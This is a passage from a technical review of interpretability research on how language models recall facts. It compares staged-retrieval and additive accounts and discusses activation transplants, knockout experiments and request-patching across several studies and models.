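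For "plays the sport of", neither the correct answer's log probability nor its lead over the answer to the other prompt fell on average. For "is in the country of", the log probability didn't fall either, but the lead shrank slightly, so the relation heads seem to carry at least a little information about the landmark. Chughtai and colleagues also noticed that the transplant tended to help when the model had given the correct answer a low probability. They suggest that the transplant changes some internal "confidence" feature.

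The results for sports are good evidence that these heads' outputs don't depend on the subject, which is one of the requirements for a relation code. But the test never changes the relation, so it doesn't show that these outputs can switch the answer from a capital to a language. Gains and losses can also cancel out in averages over many pairs.

The independence may also be weaker in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head in layer 26 promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head promoted much the same sports for every player. Information about the player had apparently moved into the relation's tokens, where the head read it. The researchers conclude that larger models probably use more sophisticated circuits.

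### Where the additive view parts from staged retrieval

Staged retrieval requires the relation to reach the final token before attention heads extract the attribute. In the additive view the order doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order. A subject head could raise the score of "Paris" before or after a relation head raises the scores of capitals, and neither has to influence the other. Agarwal's finding that the relation controls the final token earlier than the subject does is compatible with the additive view but not predicted by it. A direct contribution to the score should also work without later layers, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that function vectors do almost nothing when added in late layers.

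Every transformer's output is a sum of its components' outputs, so showing that the relation and subject contributions add up isn't enough to support the additive view. The important claim is that the subject's contribution stays roughly the same when the relation changes. Direct logit attribution can't establish this on its own, because it measures what a head copied from a subject such as "France" but doesn't explain why the head attended to that subject as strongly as it did.

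In a separate analysis, Chughtai and colleagues plotted the attention of subject heads on prompts about Michael Jordan with different relations. The basketball head attended to his name about equally in all of them. The layer-17 head attended to it more when the prompt asked for a country or city, as staged retrieval predicts. The researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant.

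Later work suggests that the relation's effect on which heads attend to the subject matters more than this view implies. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, changing the relation altered which heads attended to the subject's last token far more than changing the year did. They then took the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation and removed what these heads copied from that token. This changed the model's top word in 52 to 67% of prompts. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads with similar contributions changed it in 8 to 12%.

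The comparison with the year is uneven because changing the relation alters several words, including the final one. The removal experiment also doesn't test changing the relation while holding attention to the subject fixed. But these heads clearly matter, and how much they draw on the subject depends on the question, so the subject's contribution probably depends on the relation in these models.

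The same study also found some support for the additive view. The year reaches the answer by two routes, one through the subject's vector and one directly to the final token. Niwa and colleagues measured how much each route on its own increased the correct answer's lead over an answer from another year. The two gains summed to within 5% of the gain from both routes together in three models, and fell 7% short in the fourth. But both routes carry the year, so the result doesn't show that the subject's and the relation's contributions add up.

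Both views are consistent with the finding that the subject's last token holds many attributes. Both also predict that blocking the relation words will hurt the answer, because the relation heads lose their source in the additive view and the final token loses its query in the other. The additive view more easily explains why attention could often still extract the right answer after Geva and colleagues blocked those words, since subject heads extract attributes regardless of the question.

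The additive and staged-retrieval accounts are closest on mixed heads, which depend on both the subject and the relation. For Michael Jordan's sport, one mixed head in layer 22 gave "basketball" 0.40 points from the subject's tokens and 1.03 from the relation's. It gave "games" slightly more from the relation's tokens, 1.08, but "basketball" had the higher total, 1.43 to 1.35. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as two separate contributions within one head. But a head's attention weights must sum to one, so attending more to the relation leaves less for the subject, and the two contributions can't be fully independent. A supporter of staged retrieval could say that the relation steers this head towards Michael Jordan.

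Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine the two views in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They describe relation heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama that add relation-related words to the final token, as in the additive view, but they think these words then guide later components.

Popovič and Färber's probes roughly indicate where the relation information comes from. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 91% to 65%, still well above chance, when a probe had only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token. Most of the difference presumably comes from relation words elsewhere in the prompt, which fits both views. The probe could reach 65% because the relation affects how strongly heads attend to the subject, or only because different relations apply to different kinds of subject.

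## Does the relation reach the final token before the subject's attribute?

Staged retrieval requires a stretch of layers in which the final token already encodes "capital of" but not yet "Paris". The 2023 knockout experiments suggested that such a stretch exists. Agarwal looked for it with layer-by-layer transplants in a 2026 ICML workshop paper and found that the relation came first in all four models tested. Other groups' results mostly agree on this order, at least for transformers, but the number of layers between the two depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and some relations may reverse the order.

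### Two transfer curves

The four models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2, which have 28 to 36 layers. The prompts came from eight families with fixed templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "The past tense of walk is". Capitals and official languages had 33 prompts each, plurals 27, past tenses and present participles 21 each, and opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols 12 each. The "subject" here can therefore be a verb or a chemical element as well as a country.

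In each run, Agarwal replaced the final token's whole vector at one layer of a receiver prompt with the vector from a donor prompt. In the test of relation transfer, the receiver prompt asked for France's capital and the donor prompt for France's official language, and the transplant succeeded if the output was "French". In the test of subject transfer, the donor prompt asked for Japan's capital instead, and the transplant succeeded if the output was "Tokyo". Repeating both tests at every second layer gives a relation curve, averaged over six pairs of relations, and a subject curve, averaged over the eight families.

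The onset of a curve is the layer at which transfer starts to work reliably:

onset = first tested layer where the transfer rate is above 0.4, provided that it is also above 0.4 at the next tested layer

The second condition stops a spike at a single layer from counting.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Subject onset | Gap | Gap with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
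| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

*Onset layers from Agarwal. The threshold is 0.4 except in the last column.*

In Llama-3-8B, a transplant at layer 10 could often turn a question about a capital into one about a language, but transplants couldn't reliably turn France's capital into Japan's until layer 20. The paper describes the gaps between the layers where these two effects begin as 10 to 16 "tested layers", but these are differences between layer numbers. The experiment tested only every other layer, so the gaps are five to eight tested layers.

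The subject curve doesn't show whether the donor's vector holds the finished answer or still holds "Japan" and "capital of" as separate pieces. This matters for the offset view, in which the final token represents the country before the capital.

### Checking for copied answers

Because both prompts in the relation test are about France, the output "French" could be copied from the donor's answer. As a control, Agarwal used a donor about Japan's language with the same receiver about France's capital. At the layer where this worked best in each model, the output combined the donor's relation with the receiver's subject ("French") in 79 to 86% of cases. The output was the donor's answer ("Japanese") never in two models, in 4% of cases in a third and in 11% in Phi-2.

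This is strong evidence that the model doesn't simply work out Paris at "France" and copy it to the final token.

Agarwal then used the same kind of pairing to compare the two signals at every tested layer. In the middle layers, the donor's relation had the stronger effect while the receiver kept its own subject. In the late layers, the donor's whole answer had the stronger effect. This change occurred at layer 18 in both Llama models, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 in Phi-2, within one tested layer of the subject onsets.

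The competition and the control peak at the same layers, which the paper also counts as converging evidence. But it illustrates both with the same donor and receiver, Japan's language and France's capital, so the peaks were almost certain to match. The match with the subject onset is more informative because that curve comes from different pairs of prompts.

The remaining controls mostly came out as they should. Random vectors produced one of the expected answers in at most 0.8% of cases, and putting back the receiver's own vector left the output unchanged in at least 99.2%. Donors from unrelated questions almost never transferred their relation, but in the late layers they overwrote the answer in 92 to 97% of cases. By that depth, the final token's vector largely determines the output, whatever question it came from. Subject transfer in the late layers therefore shows that the answer is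 nearly finished, but it is little evidence of how the model produced it.

### The subject before it reaches the final token

Agarwal concludes that the late subject onset is "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge", meaning that the model processes the subject earlier but moves the information to the final token late. The experiment transplanted vectors between prompts with the same relation and different subjects, using 83 pairs. In the early and middle layers, transplanting the subject token's vector changed the answer to the donor's in 90 to 100% of cases, while transplanting the final token's vector did so in about 2.4%. In the late layers, the final token's vector changed the answer in 88 to 97% of cases and the subject token's vector in 2 to 4%.

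The success rate near 100% in the first few layers was almost guaranteed, and it doesn't show that the subject token holds any attributes yet. Before the first layer, the vector at "France" is the stored vector for that word. Replacing it with the vector for "Japan" has the same effect as writing "Japan" in the prompt, so any model that can name Japan's capital will then answer "Tokyo".

The layer at which these transplants stop working is more useful. In Llama-3.2-3B, they stop working around layers 18 to 20. After that, changing "France" to "Japan" at its own position makes almost no difference, so the relevant information must already have reached the final token. This gives a second estimate of when that information arrives, measured at the subject's position instead of the final token. In all four models, the estimate is at or just after the subject onset.

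In the last experiment, Agarwal added directions to the stream instead of replacing whole vectors. The relation directions were average differences between prompts with the same subject and different relations. The subject directions came from particular pairs of prompts with the same relation.

| Model | Relation, middle layers | Subject, middle layers | Relation, late layers | Subject, late layers |
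|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63% | 7% | 61% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 16% | 59% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62% | 1% | 41% | 43% |
| Phi-2 | 68% | 25% | 76% | 86% |

*How often adding a direction produced the intended answer, from Agarwal. Random directions succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases.*

The relation columns add something new because they show that an average direction worked, whereas the earlier experiments moved complete vectors. Relation directions also kept working in the late layers, so the relation still matters after the subject's information arrives. The subject columns add less. If each subject direction is the difference between the two prompts' vectors, adding it at full strength turns the receiver's vector into the donor's, which repeats the transplant.

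### How firm is the gap?

The relation came first in all four models at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, so the order doesn't depend on the choice of 0.4, but the size of the gap does. In Llama-3-8B, the relation onset moves from layer 4 at the lowest threshold to layer 14 at the highest, while the subject onset only moves from 18 to 20. The subject's information takes over within a few layers, but the relation gains control gradually, so it's hard to name a single layer at which the relation arrives.

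In Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the relation onset from layer 6 to layer 14 and cuts the gap from 12 layers to 4. Because only every second layer was tested, the true gap at the 0.5 threshold could be as small as three layers.

Averaging could also distort the relation onset. A mean transfer rate of 0.4 might come from six relation pairs that each work 40% of the time, or from two pairs that almost always work and four that rarely do. In the second case, the onset would mainly describe the fastest relations. Onsets for individual relations would show which case holds, but the onset tables give only averages.

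The prompts also cover a narrow range. Each is a short sentence that names the relation, then the subject, and ends in "is". Most families test grammar or vocabulary rather than facts about the world. The main factual pair, capital and official language, has answers of different types, so the experiment can't show that the early vector specifies more than the type of answer. Agarwal acknowledges that ordinary questions and longer contexts remain untested, and claims only the order, not particular layer numbers.

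The grammar prompts are a particular concern because Wang and colleagues found the opposite order for relations of this kind. For past tenses and comparatives, restoring the final token's clean vector helped the model recover from subject noise starting at the first layer, while its effect on relation noise grew only gradually. They suspect that applying a grammatical rule doesn't need many layers of processing. The relation still comes first in Agarwal's averages, which include both grammar and factual prompts. The two studies differ in method, and also in word order if Wang and colleagues used their usual template here. But the conflict is a good reason to report results for grammar and facts separately.

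### Relation, language and attribute

When the prompt is in another language, the final token has to encode a third thing, the language of the answer. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used transplants to work out the order in which the three arrive. They studied XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), which have the same general design as the Llama models, and mT5, which processes the prompt with one stack of layers, the encoder, and writes the answer with a second, the decoder. The donor prompt was always in English, and the three experiments differed in what the donor and receiver had in common.

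| Donor | Receiver | Telling outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | "Berlin": relation without the attribute. "Paris": finished attribute |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | "Berlin" in English: language without the attribute. "París": attribute without the language |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | "París": relation without the language. "French": language without the relation |

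*The three transplant designs, after Fierro and colleagues.*

The first design is similar to Agarwal's competition. Transplants in the middle layers produced "Berlin", and transplants in later layers produced "Paris". The switch happened at the layers where the answer first became the top word in the output of attention or MLP layers. Fierro and colleagues argue that the vector didn't already contain Paris in a form that the logit lens couldn't decode, because then the earlier transplants would have produced "Paris" too.

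In the second design, the output language reached the final token before the attribute did. In EuroLLM, the answer for the receiver's country appeared in English for 75.7% of pairs when the receiver was Korean, 63.5% when it was Russian and 34.2% when it was Spanish. The donor's answer in the receiver's language, such as "París", appeared in less than 9% of pairs in every model and language.

In the third design, the relation arrived before the language. In EuroLLM, the donor's relation combined with the receiver's language in 71.4% of Korean pairs and 41.7% of Spanish pairs. In XGLM, the figures were 41.3% and 18.0%. Vietnamese was an exception in EuroLLM, at 3.9%, and several language samples contained fewer than 100 pairs.

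A weakness of this last design is that both prompts are about France, so "París" could come from a vector that already holds the answer in a language-neutral form, which later layers put into Spanish. The second design makes this unlikely, because moving such a vector into a Spanish question about Germany should also have produced "París", and it rarely did.

In the two models without a separate encoder, the relation reaches the final token first, then the language, then the attribute. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived together, at around layers 15 to 21 of the decoder's 24. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this is because every layer of mT5's decoder can attend to the same finished encoding of the prompt, so collecting one piece early has no benefit. In the other models, the vectors for earlier words keep changing from layer to layer, so it works best to collect each piece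 when it is ready. This explanation fits the 2023 finding that the relation words are ready almost immediately while the subject needs many layers of enrichment. It also suggests that the relation comes first because of the architecture, not because factual recall requires it.

Lu and colleagues found a different order in Llama-3.2-3B, where the attribute seems to come before the output language. They applied the logit lens to Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly. The English answer began to rise at around layer 10 and ranked first on average at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers. The difference may come from training data, since XGLM and EuroLLM were trained on far more non-English text, but the two groups also used different methods.

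Their study also gives some evidence that the relation's arrival at the final token helps the correct attribute emerge there. At layer 16, the relation word ranked first in 32.65% of non-English prompts, about ten percentage points less often than in English ones, and correct answers also emerged less often afterwards. Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved both rates. So did adding a single vector at layer 3, which Lu and colleagues made by averaging the final token's vector over prompts for many relations and languages. The vector can't carry a particular relation such as "religion", because it is the same for every question. It may strengthen a general process that brings the relation to the final token, or it may separately help the relation arrive and the attribute emerge.

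### Why knockout and transplants can disagree

Lu and colleagues and Agarwal both tested Llama-3.2-3B, so their methods can be compared directly. With attention knockout, Lu and colleagues found that the final token depended on both the relation words and the subject in layers 10 to 20. Agarwal's transplants separated the two, with a relation onset at layer 6 or 14, depending on the threshold, and a subject onset at layer 18. Fierro and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the two methods in EuroLLM. In their knockout experiments, the influence of the words outside the subject peaked in both early and late layers, so it didn't strictly precede the subject's. In their transplants, the relation still came before the attribute.

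A knockout detects when information moves, while a transplant detects when the information that has already arrived is enough to control the output, despite what the remaining layers add from the receiver's own words.

Suppose one attention head copies "capital of" to the final token in layer 5, and another copies it again in layer 12. Blocking attention around layer 5 does little damage because the second head still supplies the relation, so the knockout misses the first arrival. A vector transplanted at layer 6 carries "language of", but the head in layer 12 then adds "capital of" from the receiver's own prompt, and the two relations compete. Transplants may therefore fail until after layer 12, even though the relation first reached the final token in layer 5.

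A transplant onset is therefore closer to the time when information has mostly finished arriving. This also applies to the subject. While attention heads are still extracting from "France", transplanted information about Japan competes with new information about France, so the output switches to "Tokyo" only near the end of extraction. Under this reading, the results for Llama-3.2-3B fit together fairly well. The subject's information moves during layers 10 to 20 and controls the output from about layer 18. The relation has partial control as early as layer 6, perhaps for only some relations, and the final token keeps drawing on the relation words for many layers after that.

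The overlap in movement is compatible with staged retrieval, which requires the relation to be present when each head extracts the attribute. This can be true even if more of the relation arrives later.

Knockout experiments also give imprecise timing because they block several layers at once. Lu and colleagues blocked six layers at a time, so the effect plotted at layer 10 reflects roughly layers 7 to 13. Endy and colleagues used nine-layer windows, which covered 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models. In some of their Mamba models, blocking the relation words in the last layers first reduced the answer's probability and then, a little later, sharply increased it, so the curves from those models are a poor guide to when the relation arrives.

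A third method supports the original order, at least in older models. Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at each position by the sensitivity of the answer's score to it, layer by layer, in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The relation words mattered in the first few layers and then faded, while the subject's tokens mattered until about two thirds of the way through the network. This method doesn't block anything, so later heads have no loss to make up for. However, it only estimates the effect of small changes to a vector, and removing all of a word's information is a large change.

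### Does the word order matter?

All of Agarwal's templates name the relation first, while Wang and colleagues mostly put the subject first. In their noise experiments on Mistral-7B, only the relation had an effect at the final token in layers 4 to 15, and both the relation and the subject had an effect after that. They then tried two relation-first templates, "Tell me that the capital of France is" and "If I want to know the capital of France, the answer is". The relation still took effect earlier than the subject, but the gap was much less clear. They suspect that attention depends partly on a word's position in the prompt.

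Agarwal's results might suggest the opposite, since they show a wide gap in relation-first prompts. But the studies used different models, and restoring a vector after adding noise is a different test from transplanting it into another question. So it isn't yet clear whether word order changes the timing or the methods respond differently to word order.

Experiments by Niwa and colleagues give good reason to expect some effect. Their prompts put a year before the subject, and information about the year reached the subject's tokens in the early-to-middle layers, before the final token attended directly to the year. Copying the vector at the subject's last token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another raised the score of the correct answer for the first year and lowered the score of the one for the second. A generic vector for the year, estimated from other people and teams,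 reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the year's influence on each subject's vector was largely specific to that subject.

If "capital" changes the vector at "France" in the same way, some of the relation reaches the final token along with the subject, inside the subject's vector. In subject-first prompts, the relation words can instead absorb information about the subject, as the additive study found for Michael Jordan in Pythia-6.9b. A timing result from only one word order may therefore reflect this mixing.

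### What a decisive timing test would vary

A better test would prompt the same models for the same facts in both word orders, and apply both knockout and transplants to those prompts. It would measure every layer and report an onset for each relation, grouping factual and grammatical relations separately. Some prompts should also end in neutral words such as "of course", so that the final token isn't always the end of the question.

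The choice of relations matters as much as the choice of layers. A transplant between capital and largest city, with Australia as the receiver's subject, would show when the final token encodes the exact relation and not just that the answer is a city, because Australia's capital is not its largest city. The type of answer may well arrive early and the exact relation much later, which would shorten the interval that staged retrieval needs.

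Even a clear gap between the two onsets would show only their order, not whether the attribute depends on the relation. An experimenter could test for dependence by blocking the final token's attention to the relation words until, say, layer 14 of Llama-3-8B, then restoring it. If the relation selects the attribute, the subject's contribution should also arrive later, or the model should get the answer wrong. If the two contributions add up independently, the subject's contribution should arrive at its usual layer. Subject-first prompts are better for this test because "France" then comes before the relation words and can't have absorbed the relation from them.

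## Can a relation be transplanted from one factual question to another?

A relation can usually be transplanted if the vector comes from the right layers. If researchers put the final token's vector from a question about the colour of milk into a question about the taste of a blueberry, a model with 7 billion parameters will usually answer "blue". The transplant changes the relation from taste to colour but leaves the subject the same. The strength of this evidence depends on the choice of prompts and controls.

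### Running a transplant

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a donor prompt and a receiver prompt that the model answers correctly without any intervention.
2. Give them different subjects, and check that the possible outcomes are different words.
3. Run the donor prompt and record the final token's vector after a chosen layer.
4. Run the receiver prompt, put the recorded vector in the same place, and let the remaining layers finish.
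5. Score both the wanted answer (the donor's relation applied to the receiver's subject) and the donor's own answer.
6. Repeat the transplant with control vectors.

Suppose we transplant a vector from a question about the colour of milk into a question about the taste of blueberries, to make the model answer "blue". If the model doesn't know the colour of blueberries, the transplant will fail whether or not it carried over the relation. For the same reason, *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), which transplants vectors between addition problems, keeps only pairs in which the model solves both problems. Factual transplants need a further check, because "blue" answers neither of the original questions. The model has to know the colour of blueberries as well as their taste and the colour of milk.

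This filter can remove a lot of data. Mistral-7B gave the capital as its next word for 230 of Wang and colleagues' 253 countries, but the chief executive for only 67 of their 298 companies. Transplant results therefore describe facts that the model recalls easily.

Different subjects can share an answer. If the donor question asks for the language of Argentina and the receiver's subject is Mexico, "Spanish" is both the wanted answer and the donor's own. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, built their datasets so that two different questions about the same material never have the same answer, so the next word alone is enough to tell which question the model has answered.

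A relation transplant moves only the final token's vector from a donor question to a receiver question. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports an experiment that moved the vectors at every position instead. The donor was "What is the capital of Australia?" and the receiver was "What language is spoken in France?" SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, answered "Canberra" whichever layer the experimenters chose. It had to, because nothing from the question about France was left, whereas a final-token transplant leaves the vector at "France" in place.

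A drop from 90% to 3% in the score for the wanted answer could mean that the vector now holds the donor's finished answer, or that the transplant has broken the model. Scoring the donor's answer as well lets the experimenter tell which happened. Variengien and Winsor also score a third word, the receiver's original answer, to detect transplants that had no effect.

The controls rule out less interesting explanations for a success:

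- **A random vector.** France is strongly associated with "French", so perhaps any damage to the final token makes the model fall back on that word.
- **The receiver's own vector.** Putting it back should change nothing. If the answer changes, there is a bug, such as recording after one layer and inserting after another.
- **A vector from an unrelated question.** Random numbers don't resemble anything a model normally computes, so this is a tougher control. It tests whether any ordinary vector would have the same effect.

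The middle-layer relation transfers that Agarwal found passed all three controls. Other donors gave the same general pattern, so the result isn't due to a lucky choice of donor.

### Moving a relation between facts

The most detailed transplants between factual questions come from Wang and colleagues (2024). They first ran a noise experiment to find out where to transplant from. Their prompts, such as "Given France, the capital of this one is", used 3,500 subject-attribute pairs covering 22 relations, from countries and capitals to superheroes and their enemies. At the final token of Mistral-7B, they found no effect in layers 0 to 3, an effect of the relation alone in layers 4 to 15, and effects of both relation and subject from layer 16. The timing result already described is based on these ranges.

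The chat version of Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers, showed the same sequence, but its relation-only range began at layer 9 instead of layer 4. Wang and colleagues proposed that vectors in the relation-only range represent the relation and nothing about the subject, and tested this with transplants.

The experiment used ten relations with eleven subjects each. One subject appeared in the donor prompt, for example "Given milk, the color of this food is". The other ten appeared in receiver prompts about a different attribute, such as the taste of a blueberry or the texture of a cucumber. The wanted answers were the receiver subjects' colors, "blue" and "green", rather than the donor's answer, "white". Each of the eleven subjects served as the donor in turn.

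In each run they replaced the final token's vectors in every layer from the first up to an end point, moving the end point one layer at a time between runs. For the first word of the answer, this is equivalent to Agarwal's method of replacing a single layer's vector. No token in the prompt comes after the final one, so no other position can attend to it, and the layers above the end point start from the last vector replaced, regardless of the vectors below it. The two sets of results are therefore directly comparable, although the equivalence would not hold for the second word of a longer answer.

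| Relation | End point in layers 5–8 | End point in layers 9–17 | End point in layers 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7.5% / 0% | 88.3% / 3.5% | 3.3% / 94.1% |
| Country to currency | 5.0% / 0% | 91.3% / 4.1% | 6.3% / 95.3% |
| Country to language | 4.8% / 0% | 85.5% / 4.1% | 2.6% / 97.5% |
| Athlete to sport | 5.6% / 0% | 82.3% / 2.9% | 5.3% / 88.3% |
| Product to company | 8.3% / 0% | 82.3% / 8.5% | 2.9% / 92.9% |
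| Food to colour | 5.0% / 0% | 84.7% / 5.9% | 2.4% / 93.3% |

*How often the model gave the wanted answer / the donor's own answer, from Wang and colleagues. Both were zero for layers 1–4.*

For capitals, a transplant that ended in layers 9 to 17 made the model answer with the capital of the receiver's country 88.3% of the time. One that ended later made it answer with the capital of the donor's country 94.1% of the time. The other nine relations behaved almost identically. The timing is similar to Agarwal's in Llama-3-8B, another 32-layer model, where the relation began to transfer at layer 10 and the subject at layer 20. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different word orders.

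In the noise experiment by Wang and colleagues, the relation has an effect from layer 4, but their transplants only work from about layer 9. Transplants at the layers in between produced the wanted answer in only 2 to 8% of cases. One layer of the difference arises because the transplant table counts layers from 1 and the noise results count from 0.

The noise experiment is an easier test than a transplant. It counts any rise in the right answer's probability, and the relation words are damaged, so there is no competing relation. In a transplant, the wanted answer has to be the model's top prediction even though the receiving question's own relation words are intact. A vector that holds only a weak trace of "colour" could therefore pass the noise test but fail as a transplant.

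Logit-lens readings of Mistral-7B also suggest that the relation builds up slowly. For the sport played by Roberto Clemente, a baseball player, the top words at the final token after layer 7 were mostly fragments and filler such as "not" and "probably". After layer 16 they included "football", "basketball", "tennis" and "cricket", and "baseball" ranked first only in the layer-27 reading. For the capital of France, the layer-16 list contained "city", "Capital" and "London", but not "Paris". The layer-16 vectors for these two questions seem to specify the kind of answer but not the subject. For the colour of a banana, however, the layer-16 list already began with "yellow", which could be a guess about food in general or an early sign that the vector encodes the banana.

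The 80–90% success rates may overstate the effect a little. The receiver prompts often asked for things that have no definite answer, such as the height of a banana or the hobby of the singer Robert Plant. Wang and colleagues say the receiver's relation doesn't matter because the donor's overwrites it, but a model with no firm answer is easier to redirect than one about to answer "French". Their paper also doesn't report transplants with random vectors or unrelated donors. Agarwal's experiments included these controls and used receivers with definite answers, and the relation transferred nearly as often, so vague receivers probably don't explain most of the effect.

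### Prompts that name only the subject

The receiving prompt doesn't have to be a question. Wang and colleagues took the final token's vectors from the relation-only layers and inserted them into "Given France," or "France →", which contain no relation. If the vectors came from a question about another country's capital, the model should answer "Paris".

Hendel and colleagues had shown that a vector recorded after worked examples can supply the relation in a bare prompt, but it was unclear whether a vector recorded after a worded question could do the same. For most relations, it can. In both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, accuracy was about as high as when the prompt stated the relation in words, and for a few relations it was higher. Changing the donor's subject made little difference to accuracy, which is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on the subject. Vectors from worked examples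 and from worded questions both work, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the same.

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell noticeably for some more complex relations, such as a star's constellation and a company's chief executive. Hernandez and colleagues' linear map for the chief executive relation matched the model only 6% of the time. These results could suggest that the final token's vector carries "chief executive of" poorly, but they don't establish it.

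Another experiment suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues asked the models ordinary questions, such as "What is the currency of Germany?", and inserted vectors for a different relation, such as "capital of". They call this relation rewriting. For each relation, they combined ten subjects with 100 other relations to make 1,000 questions.

| Inserted relation | Answer matches the inserted relation | Answer matches after a correction in words |
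|---|---|---|
| Athlete to sport | 91.8% | 4.4% |
| Country to capital | 86.5% | 15.8% |
| Company to chief executive | 79.5% | 8.8% |
| Superhero to real name | 71.5% | 11.9% |

*From Wang and colleagues.*

The chief executive relation now worked 79.5% of the time. The rewriting test used only companies whose chief executive the model could name, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result means the vector can carry this relation in at least some prompts.

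The comparison in the last column is less impressive than it looks. There, the researchers left the model unchanged and added a sentence such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city." It would be surprising if a chat model ignored this five times out of six. The score may depend on the model giving the answer immediately, with no introductory words, though the paper doesn't specify this. The 100 original relations also included the subject's viscosity, buoyancy and brittleness, so many of the original questions had no sensible answer to override.

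The inserted vectors also work in open-ended text. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for information about France, it normally gave a general description of the country. After they inserted the vectors for "capital of", it described Paris instead. When they inserted the vectors for "currency of" and asked for information about Japan, it wrote about the yen.

### The same transplant outside factual recall

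Variengien and Winsor had already run the same experiment in 2023 on a much wider range of tasks. They divide each prompt into a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the city where the story takes place. In a factual prompt, the subject is the context and the relation is the request. They use the term "request-patching" for transplanting the donor's request to the receiver's context.

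Variengien and Winsor's collection has 15 tasks in six areas: questions about a story, translation, factual recall, keeping track of quantities, completing a repeated random pattern, and Python code. Within each task, every request has an answer in every context. Existing factual datasets don't meet this condition, because a request for a capital city, for example, has no answer when the subject is a person. So they built two new datasets, with questions about 94 countries and 243 notable people. This avoids the vague receivers that weaken the results of Wang and colleagues.

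They tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task where the model was right more than 70% of the time. For each combination they drew 100 random pairs of prompts, transplanted the final token's vector at every layer, and measured

normalised probability = P(wanted answer after the transplant) / average P(right answer) without any transplant

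A value of 1 means that the model is as confident in the wanted answer as it normally is in a correct one.

In Pythia-2.8b, transplants below layer 13 didn't change the model's answer to a question about a story. Transplants at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the receiver's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary questions. Transplants after layer 27 made it give the donor's own answer. All the prompts ended with "The answer is", so that ending couldn't have conveyed which question was asked. The other models showed the same three stages, with the donor's question taking effect between 40 and 80% of the way through the network.

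In 98 of the 106 combinations, the normalised probability reached at least 0.7 at the best layer. This is a strong result, though slightly inflated because the best layer was picked separately for each combination. Most of the 15 tasks ask the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and only two, those about countries and people, require it to recall a fact from training. In those two, Variengien and Winsor found that the donor's relation transferred while the receiver's subject stayed, which they note fits the separate stages described by Geva and colleagues.

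Transplanting a request can also overcome a deliberate distraction. Variengien and Winsor inserted a Russian sentence naming the wrong city, repeated seven times, between a story and a question about the story's city. Pythia-12b's accuracy fell to 15.5%. Transplanting the final token's vector from one clean prompt, about a different story, raised it to 97.5%. In a smaller model, Pythia-410m, the same method raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5% with a distraction that worked on that model. The clean prompt's city was never a possible answer for the other stories, so the models weren't copying it.

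#### Where request-patching fails

One exception is the repeated-pattern task in large models. The prompt lists random pairs such as "etmNX:TzgIS" and ends by repeating the first half of one pair, and the model has to supply the second half. The request here is the repeated string, so a transplant should make the model look up the donor's string in the receiver's list. This happens in smaller models, but in large ones the effect is weak or absent at every layer.

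Variengien and Winsor suggest that the task is too easy for a large model. Copying the string to the final token and finding its partner could each take a single layer, and a large model has enough attention heads to do both several times over in neighbouring layers. Some heads would then retrieve answers while others were still copying the request. A transplant at a low layer would come before the receiver's request had fully arrived, and one at a high layer would come after part of the donor's answer was already present, with no layer in between that avoids both problems. They didn't test this explanation, but it's plausible.

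If this explanation is right, a failed transplant isn't evidence that the model lacks a code for the request. The explanation would also account for why the method suits facts like a country's capital, where the final token has the relation for several layers before much of the attribute arrives. For the same reason, it should be harder to transplant the grammatical relations for which Wang and colleagues found that the subject takes effect before the relation. They list such relations as a limit of their method.

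### Comparison with an ordinary run

A transplant puts a model into a state that no prompt would produce. For example, the final token encodes a question about a character's name, while the words before it form a question about the season. The model might answer correctly through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

Variengien and Winsor checked this in Pythia-2.8b with a third prompt that combined the receiver's story with the donor's question. The model answers the donor's question on this prompt without a transplant, so they could compare its internals in that ordinary run with those after a transplant. The transplant gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. The attention heads that copy the name from the story behaved much as they did in the ordinary run, though they attended to the name about 7% less and contributed about 11% less to its score.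 The MLP layers contributed about 5% more.

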